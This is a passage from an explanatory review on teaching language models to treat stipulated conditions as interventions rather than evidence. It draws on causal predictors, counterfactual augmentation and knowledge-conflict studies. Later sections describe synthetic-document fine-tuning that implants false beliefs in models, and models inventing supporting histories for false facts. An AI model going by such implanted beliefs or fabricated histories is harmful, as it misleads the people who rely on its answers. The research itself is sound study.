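The boundary between facts and reports is also unsettled. The paper gives "The Earth orbits the Sun" as an example of a fact, and LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* adds that smoking increases the risk of lung cancer. Neither is a direct measurement, a program's output or a proof. Elsewhere, Bengio and colleagues count scientific theories as communication acts when people communicate them. Even a thermometer reading reaches the dataset through somebody's record of it. How a statement is classified matters because the ideal predictor treats every factual record as certainly true, so no later evidence can correct a false one. Defaulting to communication acts limits these errors, and the paper recommends data-quality checks and more frequent abstention for those that remain.

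Contested claims are also difficult because philosophers disagree about whether a sentence like "torture is wrong" can be true or false. Training only requires a record of who said it, and nobody disputes that such a record can be true. This helps less when someone wants to stipulate the claim itself, because the argument for the predictor's accuracy covers only claims with a definite truth value.

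### Setting the published prediction

Factual notation puts the probability of injury reports at 0.34, and a user who wants the interventional answer of 0.068 needs something else. The one kind of intervention in Bengio and colleagues' design, setting the published prediction, has a narrower purpose. Such a prediction can change the outcome it predicts, as when a price forecast moves the market. Their Requirement 3.28 therefore says that training must teach the predictor to answer queries of the form

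Q(y | x, do(Q̃(a | b) = q))

*Q* is the predictor and *Q̃* is what the system publishes. The query is the probability of *y* given *x* if the system publishes *q* as the probability of *a* given *b*. Treating the system's own output as an intervention follows *Shaking the foundations*, which did the same for model-generated text.

An invented extension of the recall example shows why the notation matters. Suppose the system publishes a forecast of 0.34 for injury reports only when it has learned of a recall, and that publishing any forecast q prompts customer complaints that add 0.3q to the probability of injury reports. Someone who sees the system publish 0.34 can infer that there was a recall, and hence probably a fault, and should put the probability of reports at 0.34 + 0.102, or 0.44. If the operators instead force the system to publish 0.34 about a randomly chosen product, the probability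 of a fault stays at 0.10 and the probability of reports is 0.068 + 0.102, or 0.17.

In the second case the published forecast is wrong, since it gives 0.34 for something with a probability of 0.17. Bengio and colleagues define a forecast as consistent if it remains the predictor's answer after allowing for its own publication:

q = Q(y | x, do(Q̃(y | x) = q))

With these figures, q = 0.068 + 0.3q, so the consistent forecast is 0.097. Other cases have several solutions or none. One objection to the whole design is that a predictor has no definite target when its predictions affect their own outcomes. The authors reply that, for any given q, the do() query has a single correct answer. A separate program around the predictor chooses among the values of q, and that program has to follow explicit criteria that people can audit.

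The paper makes two brief suggestions for teaching the notation. One is to show the predictor do-statements generated from sampled causal subgraphs. The paper doesn't go into detail, but developers might take a few variables with the arrows between them (a fault leads to a recall, which leads shops to clear their shelves), set one of them, and calculate what happens to the others. The arrows and probabilities would come from a model's own beliefs about causes. Such examples could teach the predictor to use do() consistently with those beliefs but could not correct the beliefs.

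The other suggestion is to create toy situations in which a prediction affects its outcome and to add the results to the training data. One suitable example appears in the paper for a different purpose. A marker moves one step left or right at a time, and the published probability of a step to the right becomes the actual probability, within limits of 1/4 and 3/4. Publishing 0.6 should produce a step to the right 60 per cent of the time, and publishing 0.9 should do so 75 per cent of the time. In less tidy situations, developers would have to choose the published number at random. If the system published high numbers only when it already expected a step to the right, the results would mix the effect of publishing a number with the reasons for publishing it.

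Such an intervention must leave beliefs about the past unchanged, where "the past" means the training data and anything that could have helped cause that data. Developers can test this by asking about a past event with and without the do-statement and comparing the answers, even if they don't know the right answer. In the recall example, the probability that a product already on sale has a fault should be 0.10 both times.

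A predictor that ignored do-statements would also pass, so developers need to check that the predictor reproduces a known effect, such as the rise in injury reports from 0.068 to 0.17. They can get known effects from toy situations.

The authors acknowledge that their formal model does not yet cover the queries that Requirement 3.28 demands. Its language consists of statements and the combinations that "and" and "not" can build from them, and it does not include do-statements. They suggest that an intervention could be treated as ordinary conditioning on an extra variable that describes how things would respond, which resembles Huber's idea of conditioning on a stronger proposition. To make this rigorous, they would have to rebuild the framework with causal mechanisms as its basic elements, which they leave to future work.

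### What arbitrary conditions would require

Requirement 3.28 covers only the predictor's own published outputs, so it does not oblige the predictor to answer queries such as do(the company recalls the product). A published prediction is a kind of report, so the requirement's notation is closest to the table row in which somebody plants a newspaper story.

Applied to other conditions, the past-future test would allow some wrong updates and block some correct ones. Suppose the user sets a recall of next year's model. A fault in that model also lies in the future, so the test would allow the predictor to raise the probability of a fault from 0.10 to 0.67, as if it had observed the recall. If the user instead sets a recall in 2019, the resulting empty shelves and refunds could have left traces in the training data. The test would therefore count them as past and block the predictor from changing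 its beliefs about them. The test works for a published prediction because the training data largely determine what the system publishes, while all the effects of publishing come later.

This also creates a risk in training, because a predictor that had seen do() applied only to its own outputs could learn the rule "infer nothing about the past" instead of "infer nothing about the causes of this condition". Both rules fit those examples and give different predictions only for other conditions. The training examples would therefore have to include interventions on many kinds of events at many dates.

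Bengio and colleagues' framework contains much of what a broader notation would need. Each of its causal models lists the direct causes of every statement and a rule for how those causes determine whether the statement is true, and no cause may come later than its effect. The predictor's ideal target assigns a probability to every such model, so do(recall) could stand for the average of the models' predictions, weighted by those probabilities. As with the interest-rate example, though, the training data may not favour one causal account over another.

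Statements with overlapping meanings are a further problem. The paper's framework cannot distinguish a model in which an object's mass in kilograms determines its mass in pounds from one in which the reverse is true. If an object weighs 10 kilograms and a user sets its mass to 5 kilograms, the second model leaves it at 22 pounds. Similarly, "the company recalled the product" and "the manufacturer ordered a recall" are separate variables, and setting one to true could leave the other false. The authors acknowledge that their framework has no built-in way to handle such logical connections, and they expect to need a framework that does.

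Finally, developers can easily run experiments on a predictor's own outputs by publishing random numbers in a toy situation, but they can't randomize a central bank's decisions. For most conditions that interest users, the right answers would have to come from other people's experiments or from causal models that might be wrong.

Bengio and colleagues offer no completed algorithm for contextualization and report no experiments. Fornasiere and colleagues explain that training would require the predictor to estimate how likely an event would be "if you were to output q", and they say that evaluating such questions accurately is an open problem. In late November 2026, the research page of LawZero, the Montreal non-profit that Bengio founded in 2025 to build Scientist AI, listed no experiments on contextualization or do-queries. But the page also omitted the July paper that sets out the requirements,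 so its list was incomplete. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

The full design starts from an untrained network, but a smaller experiment could be run sooner. Bengio and colleagues note that fine-tuning an existing language model on contextualized data could provide evidence about the approach. Comparing all four rows of the table in such an experiment would show whether the model had learned separate meanings for facts, reports and interventions.

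### Labels for date, author and type

Abram Demski proposes a more general notation in *Taking LLMs Seriously (As Language Models)*. A user who wants a pretrained model to write a news article from 2030 can put that date at the top of the prompt, but the model will also draw inferences from how the heading is laid out and what the heading omits. Demski suggests that developers label training documents with their date, author and type in a consistent format. The user could then condition on "publication date: 2030" and "media type: news article".

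A date in a separate label is harder to misread than a date in the text. A novel from 2015 may contain a newspaper article dated 2030, but its label would still give the publication year as 2015 and the type as "novel". The model would therefore have less reason to treat a 2030 label as a sign of fiction. Gemini 3 Pro treated dates that way when it took them to be in the future. But no document in the training data has a 2030 label, so nobody knows how the model will extrapolate. Demski accepts that it might still draw on science fiction, but thinks the user has a better chance of getting what they asked for.

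The general format is [data], [query] → [answer]. The data might be an article and the query "infer the date", or the data might be a date and the query "infer the text". Developers can turn one kind of example into the other by swapping the text and the date. The two directions should agree. If a model writes an article for 2019 and then dates it to 2023, it has information about how the two years differ that it didn't use when writing. Demski would calculate one direction from the other with Bayes' rule and penalise any difference between the result and the model's own answer.

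When a model infers the date of a text, Bayes' rule requires only that it spread its probability over all the dates that fit. This answers a reader's objection that some texts cannot identify their date. For example, a model asked for the day of the week and the phase of the moon on 10 January 2026 should answer "Saturday, Last Quarter". Nobody could recover the date from that answer, but one or two dates fit it in most years, and the model can spread its probability over those.

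The model needs more training than this to handle queries with several labels. Learning how texts vary with date and, separately, with type is not enough to predict what a news article from a given date looks like. Demski therefore treats queries as links in a graph whose nodes are pieces of text, and would train the model on small parts of the graph with different combinations of labels filled in.

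The links in this graph show which pieces of text are related, but not necessarily which causes which. A model therefore treats even a clearly written label as evidence. If it learned the label "product recalled: yes" from ordinary documents, it would still infer that the product was probably faulty. For the model to treat the recall as an intervention, developers would need a different label, such as "recall: imposed from outside", and training examples in which the recall carried no information about the product.

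Demski also wants answers to depend on what a query means, not how the user phrases it, so "father of" and "male parent" should give the same results. Answers to factual questions also shouldn't depend on how the data presents the facts. For example, the way a story is told can change the order in which the reader learns facts without changing which character left the house first. This resembles the distinction between facts and communication acts. If a model met this standard perfectly, "suppose the company recalled the product" would have the same effect as a more formal version, and users would have less need to search for the right wording.

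### Inferences from which conditions appear

Even when labels are perfectly consistent, a model can learn something from the presence of a label. In Demski's example, most of the training texts with author labels are academic papers, so a model could learn to write in an academic style whenever the user names an author. Demski requires that the model infer nothing from which labels the user supplies or omits, so that naming an author leads only to text that person might write.

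Suppose a writer has published 90 newspaper columns and 10 academic papers. In the training data, 10 per cent of columns and 90 per cent of papers are labelled with their author, so her name appears on nine of each. A model that learns from these labels will produce an academic paper half the time when the user asks for something she wrote, although papers are only a tenth of her work. Training for accuracy on the labelled texts will not correct this, because half of the texts labelled with her name are in fact papers.

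Hiding some labels at random during training would make a missing label less informative, but half of the texts still labelled with her name would be papers. Demski suggests borrowing from the expectation-maximization algorithm, which alternates between estimating missing information and refitting the model to the completed data. If the model recognised her style in the 81 columns and one paper that lack her name, and counted them as hers, the share of papers would fall back to 10 per cent. In practice it would miss some of them and wrongly attribute other people's texts to her, so the correction would depend on how well it could identify authors.

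Bengio and colleagues' framework makes a similar separation. It has one variable for whether a statement is true and another for which statement the dataset records. A query conditions only on the truth of a statement x, so the ideal answer doesn't treat the user's decision to mention x as evidence. A real predictor only approximates that answer and might still learn from patterns in the queries it sees during training.

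Training examples with do() could introduce such a pattern. Suppose developers generate examples of do(recall) from news stories about products, and 40 per cent of those products have a serious fault, compared with 10 per cent of products in general. The predictor could learn to associate the do-statement with a fault, and would then put the probability of injury reports at 0.21 instead of the correct 0.068. Developers can avoid this by randomly choosing which products the do-statements concern. For products already on sale, the past-future test would also reveal the mistake, because the probability of a fault would jump from 0.10 to 0.40 whenever the query included a do-statement.

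## Training on counterfactually edited text

A model learns what a label such as "imposed from outside" means only from training examples. Developers can make such examples by editing existing text. In counterfactual data augmentation, an editor takes a text and its correct label, changes one thing in the text, and changes the label only if the edit requires it. The model then trains on both versions.

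Because the two versions differ only in the edit, the pair shows the model what the label depends on. Suppose the word "horror" appears in 100 film reviews, 80 of them negative. A model trained on those reviews will treat the word as a sign of a negative review. If editors write a second version of every review with the opposite verdict but leave "horror" in place, the word appears in 100 negative and 100 positive reviews and no longer predicts the verdict. Editors can also change a detail and keep the label, such as changing "he" to "she" in a doctor's reference and keeping the rating, which teaches the model to ignore that detail.

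The editor has to choose correctly what to leave unchanged as well as what to change. Suppose a news story says that a company recalled a kettle, shops cleared their shelves and customers reported burns, and the editor changes "recalled" to "did not recall". If the burns stay in the story, training on both versions teaches the model that recalls have no effect on injuries, which is correct in this example. If the empty shelves stay too, it also teaches the model that recalls have no effect on shops, which is wrong. To edit the story properly, the editor has to know what a recall causes, which is the information a causal graph would supply.

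### Film reviews and a pizza

For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to edit film reviews so that positive ones became negative and negative ones positive, while keeping each review coherent and avoiding unnecessary changes. A small neural network trained on 1,707 of the original reviews correctly classified 79.3 per cent of other original reviews, but only 55.7 per cent of edited ones. Training on both versions raised its accuracy to 81.5 per cent on originals and 92.0 per cent on edited reviews. In simpler models trained on both versions, words such as "romantic" and "horror" stopped affecting the classification.

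The gains were smaller for BERT, a pre-trained Google model that already did fairly well on the edited reviews. Training it on the mixed set instead of the same number of unedited reviews raised its accuracy on Amazon product reviews from 80.0 to 85.1 per cent but lowered its accuracy on ordinary film reviews from 90.2 to 88.5 per cent.

Two workers who edited the same review usually changed different words, with an average overlap of about 25 per cent. Any one edit therefore changes only some of the words that matter. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, showed that a model can learn to ignore the words that editors leave unchanged. In one of their examples, a sentence about a lady whose two children are eating a pizza implies that "the two children near the lady are eating something". An editor can make the second statement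 false by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". If every editor changes the verb, the number of children is the same in the true and false versions, so it looks as irrelevant as "horror" did in the film reviews.

Joshi and He proved a version of this for a simple linear model. If the edited features carry less than about 77 per cent of the reliable signal, augmentation makes the model worse on test data where misleading cues no longer match the labels. They found the same effect in experiments with RoBERTa, a stronger relative of BERT. Compared with training on ordinary data, training on pairs that differed only by inserted words raised accuracy on other insertions from 74.9 to 79.3 per cent, but cut accuracy on edits involving negation from 69.3 to 55.0 per cent.

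The editors' habits also introduced new misleading cues. They often made a statement false by adding "not", so models trained on their edits relied more on negation words and did worse when a statement contained "not" without contradicting anything. On sentence pairs from other sources, the edited data helped only when there were fewer than about 2,000 training examples. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) had already found no improvement in generalization on the same kind of task. In Joshi and He's experiments, a wider variety of edits improved results even when the amount of data stayed fixed.

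### Passages that contradict the model

A film review's label only loosely resembles a stipulation. A passage in a question-answering task resembles one more closely, because developers can edit the passage to contradict what the model learned in training, then train the model to answer from it.

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) automated the editing. Their program finds questions whose answer is a person, date, number, organisation or place, and replaces that answer throughout the passage with another of the same type. In one passage, the United States declares war on Taiwan in April 1917 instead of on Germany, and the correct answer to "Who did US fight in world war 1?" becomes Taiwan. They tested models on questions the models had answered correctly from the original passages. A model fine-tuned on Google search questions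 rarely gave the substituted answer to more than half of the questions. One fine-tuned on news gave the original answer up to 75 per cent of the time. Larger models gave the original answer more often. Training on substituted passages reduced this error to negligible levels and improved performance on questions from other sources.

This training may make a model treat whatever it reads as true, or forget facts it learned earlier. In *DisentQA*, Neeman, Aharoni and colleagues (2022) trained a model to give two answers, one from the passage and one from memory. In one example, the question is which country borders both Belarus and Romania, and the edited passage gives Brazil as the answer. The passage target is "Brazil" and the memory target is "Ukraine". If the passage is empty or about something else, the passage target is "unanswerable" and the memory target is still "Ukraine".

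Training on all these kinds of example raised accuracy on edited passages from 66.8 to 84.9 per cent and slightly lowered accuracy on unedited ones, from 79.3 to 78.1. Without the empty and unrelated passages in training, the model's answer from memory matched its answer from the passage in 92 per cent of the edited cases, compared with 18 per cent with them. Even the full mixture did not completely separate memory from the passage. When the edited passage named Robert Remak as the founder of psychoanalysis, the model also gave Remak as its answer from memory. Its answers from memory were also more accurate with an edited passage (45 per cent) than with no passage (31 per cent), presumably because it was using clues in the passage.

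A two-answer format suits stipulations well because it gives the user both an answer under the stated condition and the model's view of the real world. It would work even better if the answer "from the passage" could also draw on other knowledge, but in these datasets that answer is nearly always a name copied from the text.

*Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory* (Li, Rawat and colleagues, 2022) describes knowledge-aware fine-tuning, which trains a model to give a single answer and to take it from any passage that implies one, even if that answer is false. For instance, if the passage places the meeting that dissolved the Warsaw Pact in Russia instead of Hungary, the target is Russia. If the passage doesn't imply an answer, the target is the answer the model gave without a passage before fine-tuning. After this training, the largest model tested, Google's PaLM 540B, followed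 false passages 24 times as often as it did after ordinary fine-tuning and was six times as good at avoiding answers taken from irrelevant passages.

Much of the improvement came from removing examples whose passages don't support the target answer. Ordinary question-answering data contain many of these, and they teach a model to ignore the passage. Removing them raised the rate at which PaLM 62B followed false passages from 15 to 52 per cent, even without edited passages in the training data. Training on edited passages also had little effect on answers given without a passage: PaLM 540B gave the false answers from training 0.7 per cent of the time, compared with 0.6 per cent before training. A model can therefore learn to accept false conditions in a prompt without giving the same false answers when those conditions are absent.

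Researchers still disagree about how much of this training recent models need. The survey *Conflicts in Texts* (2025) cites some studies in which models relied too much on memory and others in which they deferred to the passage. In one study it covers, models accepted a coherent false passage when it was the only evidence but favoured their memory when the prompt contained evidence on both sides. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) also reports that models almost always give the passage's answer when a whole, coherent paragraph supports it.

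A passage's plausibility also affects how well models follow it. On tasks that depend on the passage, *Task Matters* (2025) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower when an implausible passage contradicted its knowledge than when there was no conflict. Tasks that mostly involve copying did not show this general pattern. Developers can also train for faithfulness without writing false passages. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model earns reward when a judge agrees that the context supports its answer, even if the answer seems false. Adding this reward during training on unrelated data substantially improved scores on a test with counterfactual passages but slightly lowered accuracy elsewhere.

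### Combining a false premise with stored facts

A model can copy "Taiwan" from a passage without using any other facts. But a stipulation is useful only if the model can combine it with facts it has already learned. Yamin and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning teaches models to do this by training GPT-4o on 160 counterfactual questions with worked explanations. Its accuracy rose to about 90 per cent when the premise was new information, but hardly improved when the premise contradicted what it had already learned.

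The experiment also tested irrelevant premises, such as telling a model that fatty food causes heart attacks and then asking whether heavy rain leads to flooding. Fine-tuning made GPT-4o better at ignoring these premises but Llama 3.1 8B worse. With only 160 examples, the experiment provides little evidence about what a large training set would do, but it suggests that a model won't learn the skill from a few demonstrations.

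Commercial models have also had training that rewards factual answers, which could explain why GPT-4o resisted false premises. To remove that influence, Yamin and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on an artificial world of entities and relations. Each model first memorised direct links, equivalent to "the Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "Paris is in France". Training continued until the model could combine links that it had never seen together. The researchers then fine-tuned it on questions with a counterfactual premise, in equal numbers of three kinds:

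| What the premise changes | Equivalent question in English | What the model must do |
|---|---|---|
| The first link | If Paris were in Spain, what language would people speak there? | Use the premise, then recall a fact about Spain |
| The second link | If Paris were in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand? | Recall where the tower is, then use the premise |
| Neither | If New York were in Canada, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand? | Ignore the premise and recall both facts |

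The model quickly learned to repeat the place named in the premise. This shortcut gives the right answer, Italy, to the second question and the wrong answer, Canada, to the third. Further training never produced a model that did well on all three. Questions with an irrelevant premise remained difficult, although they made up a third of the training set.

Yamin and colleagues conclude that this sort of fine-tuning degrades stored knowledge. To check whether fine-tuning alone was the cause, they trained the model on another new task, writing out the intermediate steps of ordinary factual questions. It reached 100 per cent accuracy, so the damage has something to do with overriding facts. However, a model that answers poorly when given an irrelevant premise may still have the facts stored and be copying from the premise instead. Asking the same questions without any premise would show whether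 fine-tuning had erased the facts or taught the model not to use them.

The results were much better when the counterfactual questions were part of the original training, with accuracy approaching 100 per cent even on the hardest of the three kinds. A special token before each counterfactual question made learning faster, but the model also succeeded without it. This fits the explanation in *Better Think Thrice* (2026) that language models struggle with counterfactual questions because their training covers only the factual part of the space of possible questions. The artificial world is very small, and each premise changes a single link, so the result may not carry over to a full-sized model. It is still a reason to introduce marked stipulations during pre-training instead of in a brief final stage.

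### Asking about causes

A model could score perfectly on every dataset described so far and still give 0.34 for injury reports after an imposed recall. The film-review labels concern the reviewer's opinion, the answers for the substituted passages are the substituted names, and Yamin and colleagues' questions are all about the consequences of the premise. A model that reads about a war with Taiwan in 1917 might infer that the United States had fallen out with Japan, which ruled the island at the time. None of the questions are about Japan, so the model is not penalized for this inference. These datasets train a model to accept a condition, but they don't change the beliefs about causes it got from ordinary training, which lead it to treat the condition as evidence. CoBe does count altered causes as errors, but it is a benchmark, not a training set.

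Li and colleagues' rule for irrelevant passages comes closest to an exception. They call a passage relevant only if it logically implies an answer. "The company recalled the kettle" doesn't imply that the kettle has a serious fault, so the target for a question about the fault would be the model's answer without the passage, 0.10. That happens to be correct for an intervention. But a recall doesn't logically imply that shops clear their shelves either, so the rule would set the target for the shelves at 0.14 instead of 0.95. It would also set the same targets for a recall that the user had merely read about. Taken literally, the rule would teach a model to ignore evidence short of proof. In practice, this problem rarely arose, because most of their irrelevant passages were random or lacked the answer.

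A training pair that does penalise inference to causes needs the same condition under two readings, with questions about both its causes and its effects. The kettle story could supply one:

| Condition | Serious fault | Injury reports | Off the shelves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed: the company recalled the kettle | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.95 |
| Set: the company recalled the kettle | 0.10 | 0.068 | 0.95 |

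This is counterfactual data augmentation with the label "observed" or "set" as the edited feature. Changing the label changes the targets for the fault and the injury reports but not for the shelves. Developers could simulate many kettles with the figures from the recall example. For "observed", they would keep the kettles that the company chose to recall, two-thirds of which have the fault. For "set", they would pick kettles at random and impose the recall, so one in ten would have the fault. The model would then learn the probabilities from yes-or-no outcomes, so developers would not need to write them into the training data.

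The usual training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual outcome. On the "set" examples, a model that outputs 0.67 for the question about the fault has an average penalty of 1.03, compared with 0.33 for a model that outputs 0.10. Training therefore pushes strongly towards 0.10. If the only question were whether the shops cleared their shelves, both models would output 0.95 and have equal penalties. The shelves question is still needed to detect a model that ignores every sentence marked "set".

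Joshi and He's result also applies to these pairs. If the correct answer about the fault were 0.10 in every "set" example, the model could learn to give the base rate whenever it saw the mark and ignore the rest of the story. Some examples should therefore contain other evidence about the fault. Suppose a laboratory test comes back positive for 80 per cent of faulty kettles and 10 per cent of sound ones. After a positive test, the probability of a fault is 0.47 if the recall was set and 0.94 if it was observed. To get both right, the model has to use the test result in both cases but treat the recall as evidence only when it was observed.

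Using identical sentences under both labels also avoids the problem that edited text often looks edited. BERT distinguished Kaushik and colleagues' edited reviews from the originals with 77 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Neeman and colleagues suspected that their model sometimes detected that an altered passage was unnatural. A model trained on clumsily edited recall stories might learn to use awkward prose as the cue to intervene, and then fail to intervene for a user who writes well.

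### Making the condition true in the training data

Developers could instead change the training data so that the condition holds throughout. One method is to remove everything that contradicts it. Li and colleagues point out that this is extremely difficult even for a single fact, because a corpus may mention it in many places and imply it in many more. If developers deleted every report of the 2022 interest-rate rises, the corpus would still contain articles about a bank that failed in 2023 after its bonds lost value, and a good predictor could infer the rises from those.

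Adding documents is easier than removing them. In synthetic document fine-tuning, a language model writes thousands of articles, textbook passages and other texts that treat a false statement as true, and another model trains on them. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 such documents for each false fact, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. One false fact was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the normal temperature is about 350°F. The trained model used 450°F when writing oven software, and the false fact also affected its estimates of how much bakeries spend on maintenance.

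The researchers compared this with the most effective of 20 system prompts written to be as convincing as possible. The prompted model also used the false fact in related tasks, but often gave it up when another model argued against it or when told to rely on common sense. The model trained on documents usually kept its belief and sometimes argued back. Beliefs that contradict basic science were less stable. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems, but recognised it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

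A belief of this kind is the wrong result for someone who wanted a stipulation. It applies to every query instead of one, so the model gives wrong answers to people who ask about real cakes. A user who stipulates a recall also does not need the model to defend it against all objections.

The documents also contain inferences about causes. Before generating the documents, Slocum and colleagues write a "universe context", several paragraphs describing a world where the fact holds, including supporting background and consequences. The context settles ambiguities that a single sentence leaves open. If gravity follows an inverse cube law, for example, it can specify whether the Earth's year has a different length or something keeps it the same. The interest-rate sentence needs this kind of detail. But a context meant to make a recall believable would naturally explain why the company ordered it,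 and the obvious explanation is a dangerous fault.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, avoided having to train the model separately for each fact. They put a false fact in a special tag at the start of the prompt, followed by a synthetic document that assumed the fact was true. They then trained the model to predict the document. After training on many of these pairs, the model should treat any fact in the tag as true, including facts not seen in training.

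Their main tests used Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They counted an answer as showing belief if it relied on the fact and never named the prompt as the source. On simple questions about new facts, the rate of such answers was 0.09 before training, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. As in Joshi and He's experiments, variety mattered more than volume. Adding facts helped far more than adding documents about each fact, which brought little improvement beyond about 100 documents per fact. New facts from the same generator as the training facts were easier than facts from other sources. For facts from two public datasets, the rate was only about 0.16 after 100 training facts and about 0.6 after 4,000.

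The fact is in the prompt, so the user can change or remove it, as a stipulation requires. A model trained on documents alone often asserted false facts when there was no tag, so Sutradhar and Roger added ordinary questions with no tag, an empty tag or a tag containing an irrelevant fact, and trained the model to answer them as it had before. Li and colleagues had found the same remedy for irrelevant passages four years earlier.

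The model's activations suggest that it treats the tagged facts as true internally, not just in its output. Sutradhar and Roger used a Jacobian lens, which translates activations partway through the model into words. When the original model read a false fact, the lens produced words such as "false" and "incorrect" unusually often. After training, it produced them no more often for false facts in the tag than for true ones. Models fine-tuned on a single false fact had lost the ability to tell real things from invented ones, such as Hogwarts or a made-up river, but the model trained on tagged facts kept most of it. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), a paper on transferring implanted beliefs between versions of a model, includes a similar test.

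Some answers that the paper counts as failures would be acceptable for stipulations. Qwen3.6-27B, a larger model, relied on the tagged fact about 90 per cent of the time, but at most 20 per cent of its answers did so without mentioning the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger count an answer beginning "the provided facts state" as a failure because they want to study how models behave when they really hold a false belief. Someone who asks "suppose the company recalled the kettle" would usually be glad if the model said it was answering under that assumption. Penalising such remarks with reinforcement learning, as Sutradhar and Roger also tried, makes the answers less honest and doesn't make the stipulation work better.

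The more serious problem is that the models invent a past that would explain the stated fact. One model was given the false fact that the Titanic sank near Hawaii in 1925 after hitting a whale, and was then asked about the ship's planned route and passengers. It answered that the ship had been rebuilt in 1920 and that a Pacific route from Southampton to Honolulu had opened in 1923. Its training rewarded this kind of answer, because the synthetic documents often elaborate on a fact with supporting detail. If the stated fact were a recall, the equivalent would be inventing a convincing history of the fault.

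Different documents could train the same kind of model to treat a condition as an intervention. For the tag "set: the company recalled the kettle", the documents would describe shops clearing their shelves, but laboratory inspections would find the fault in only one kettle in ten. Documents for the tag "observed" would report the fault in two out of three. Sutradhar and Roger's results suggest that this training would require thousands of conditions, with perhaps 100 documents each. The language model writing the documents would have to work out which facts are causes and which are effects for every condition, and the best models in CoBe did this correctly in only about half of the short scenarios.

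## Training on examples of interventions

A model trained on edited text can only learn what the editor believes about causes and effects. Records of real interventions don't have this limit, because they show what happened after someone set the condition. The basic theory of training on such records comes from *Shaking the foundations*, by Pedro Ortega and colleagues at DeepMind, who wanted to stop a model from treating its own actions as evidence. The same mathematics applies to a condition that a user sets.

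### The prize and the frog

The smallest example has two boxes, one with a prize in it and one with a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. An expert who knows the arrangement always opens the box with the prize. A model trains on records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records leave out the arrangement. Since every recorded choice led to a prize, the model rightly predicts that any box the expert opens will contain one.

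Now the model has to choose a box itself. It has no information about where the prize is, so it picks each box with probability 1/2. Suppose it picks box 1. If it conditions on this choice, it infers that the prize must be in box 1, because the expert opened box 1 only when the prize was there. It therefore predicts a prize with certainty, as it would have if it had picked box 2. If it treats the choice as an intervention, the choice doesn't change its probabilities for where the prize is, so the probability of a prize is 1/2.

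Write θ for the arrangement, a for the choice and o for what the box turns out to contain. After opening the box, the two methods give these probabilities for the arrangement (the sign ∝ means that the values still have to be rescaled to add up to one):

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

Intervening removes P(a | θ), the probability that the expert would make this choice under this arrangement. The last term stays, so the model still learns from what is in the box.

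The recall example works the same way. A recall is 18 times as likely with a serious fault as without one (0.9 against 0.05), so observing a recall multiplies the odds of a fault by 18, while imposing one leaves them unchanged. If injury reports then appear, they multiply the odds by 25 in both cases. The probability of a fault rises from 0.67 to 0.98 after an observed recall and from 0.10 to 0.74 after an imposed one.

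Removing the right term requires knowing the causal order. If opening a box determined where the prize was, the same records would justify complete confidence of finding a prize, even under intervention.

### Losing and growing more confident

A longer example uses a gambling machine with five arms. The best arm pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. The expert pulls the best arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. The model has all these figures but no information about which arm is best, and it imitates the expert for 20 rounds.

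The paper shows three runs for each method. When the model conditioned on its own past pulls, it settled on a wrong arm in two of the three runs. In one of these, it pulled the same wrong arm in 19 of the 20 rounds and won five times. When it treated its pulls as interventions, it tried several arms and ended up mostly pulling the best one in all three runs.

Arithmetic shows that the result of these three illustrative runs was not due to chance. A model that treats its own pulls as evidence multiplies the odds that an arm is the best, relative to any other arm, by six each time it pulls that arm. A loss divides those odds by three, so a losing pull doubles them overall, and the model becomes more confident in an arm that keeps losing. Without the factor of six, each loss would correctly lower the odds.

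Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference*, ran the same gambling machine five times for each method and saw the same pattern. They explain that the two methods differ most when the expert's choices reveal a lot about the hidden variable and the results of those choices reveal little. Many of the conditions people want to stipulate are like this. For example, a central bank's decision reveals a good deal about inflationary pressure, while its effects take months to appear and are hard to separate from those of everything else that happens in the meantime.

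### Factual and counterfactual teaching

In these examples, somebody has already written down the full causal model. A neural network trained on data has only its predictions, so its training must make those predictions interventional. *Shaking the foundations* proposes the following procedure.

1. Developers pick a hidden situation at random, such as the location of the prize, and show it to an expert but not to the model.
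2. The model gives a probability for each action the expert might take, then picks its own action at random according to those probabilities.
3. The expert names the action they would have taken. The model receives the usual penalty, which is larger the less probability it gave to that action. Nobody carries out the expert's action, and the model's history doesn't include it.
4. The model's own action takes effect. The model predicts the result and receives a second penalty, based on the probability it gave to what actually happened.
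5. The model's action and its result become part of the history, and the procedure repeats from step 2.

The paper calls the third step counterfactual teaching, because its target is what the expert would have done, and calls the fourth step factual teaching. "Counterfactual" here doesn't refer to Pearl's three-step query about a particular case.

The procedure works because the model chooses its actions without seeing the hidden situation, so those actions carry no information about it beyond what earlier results revealed. Learning to predict such histories accurately is the same as learning interventional probabilities. In the prize game, half of the boxes the model opens contain a frog, so the factual penalty is lowest when the model gives a prize a probability of 1/2. An appendix proves the general case, assuming the network is flexible enough to represent the right answer.

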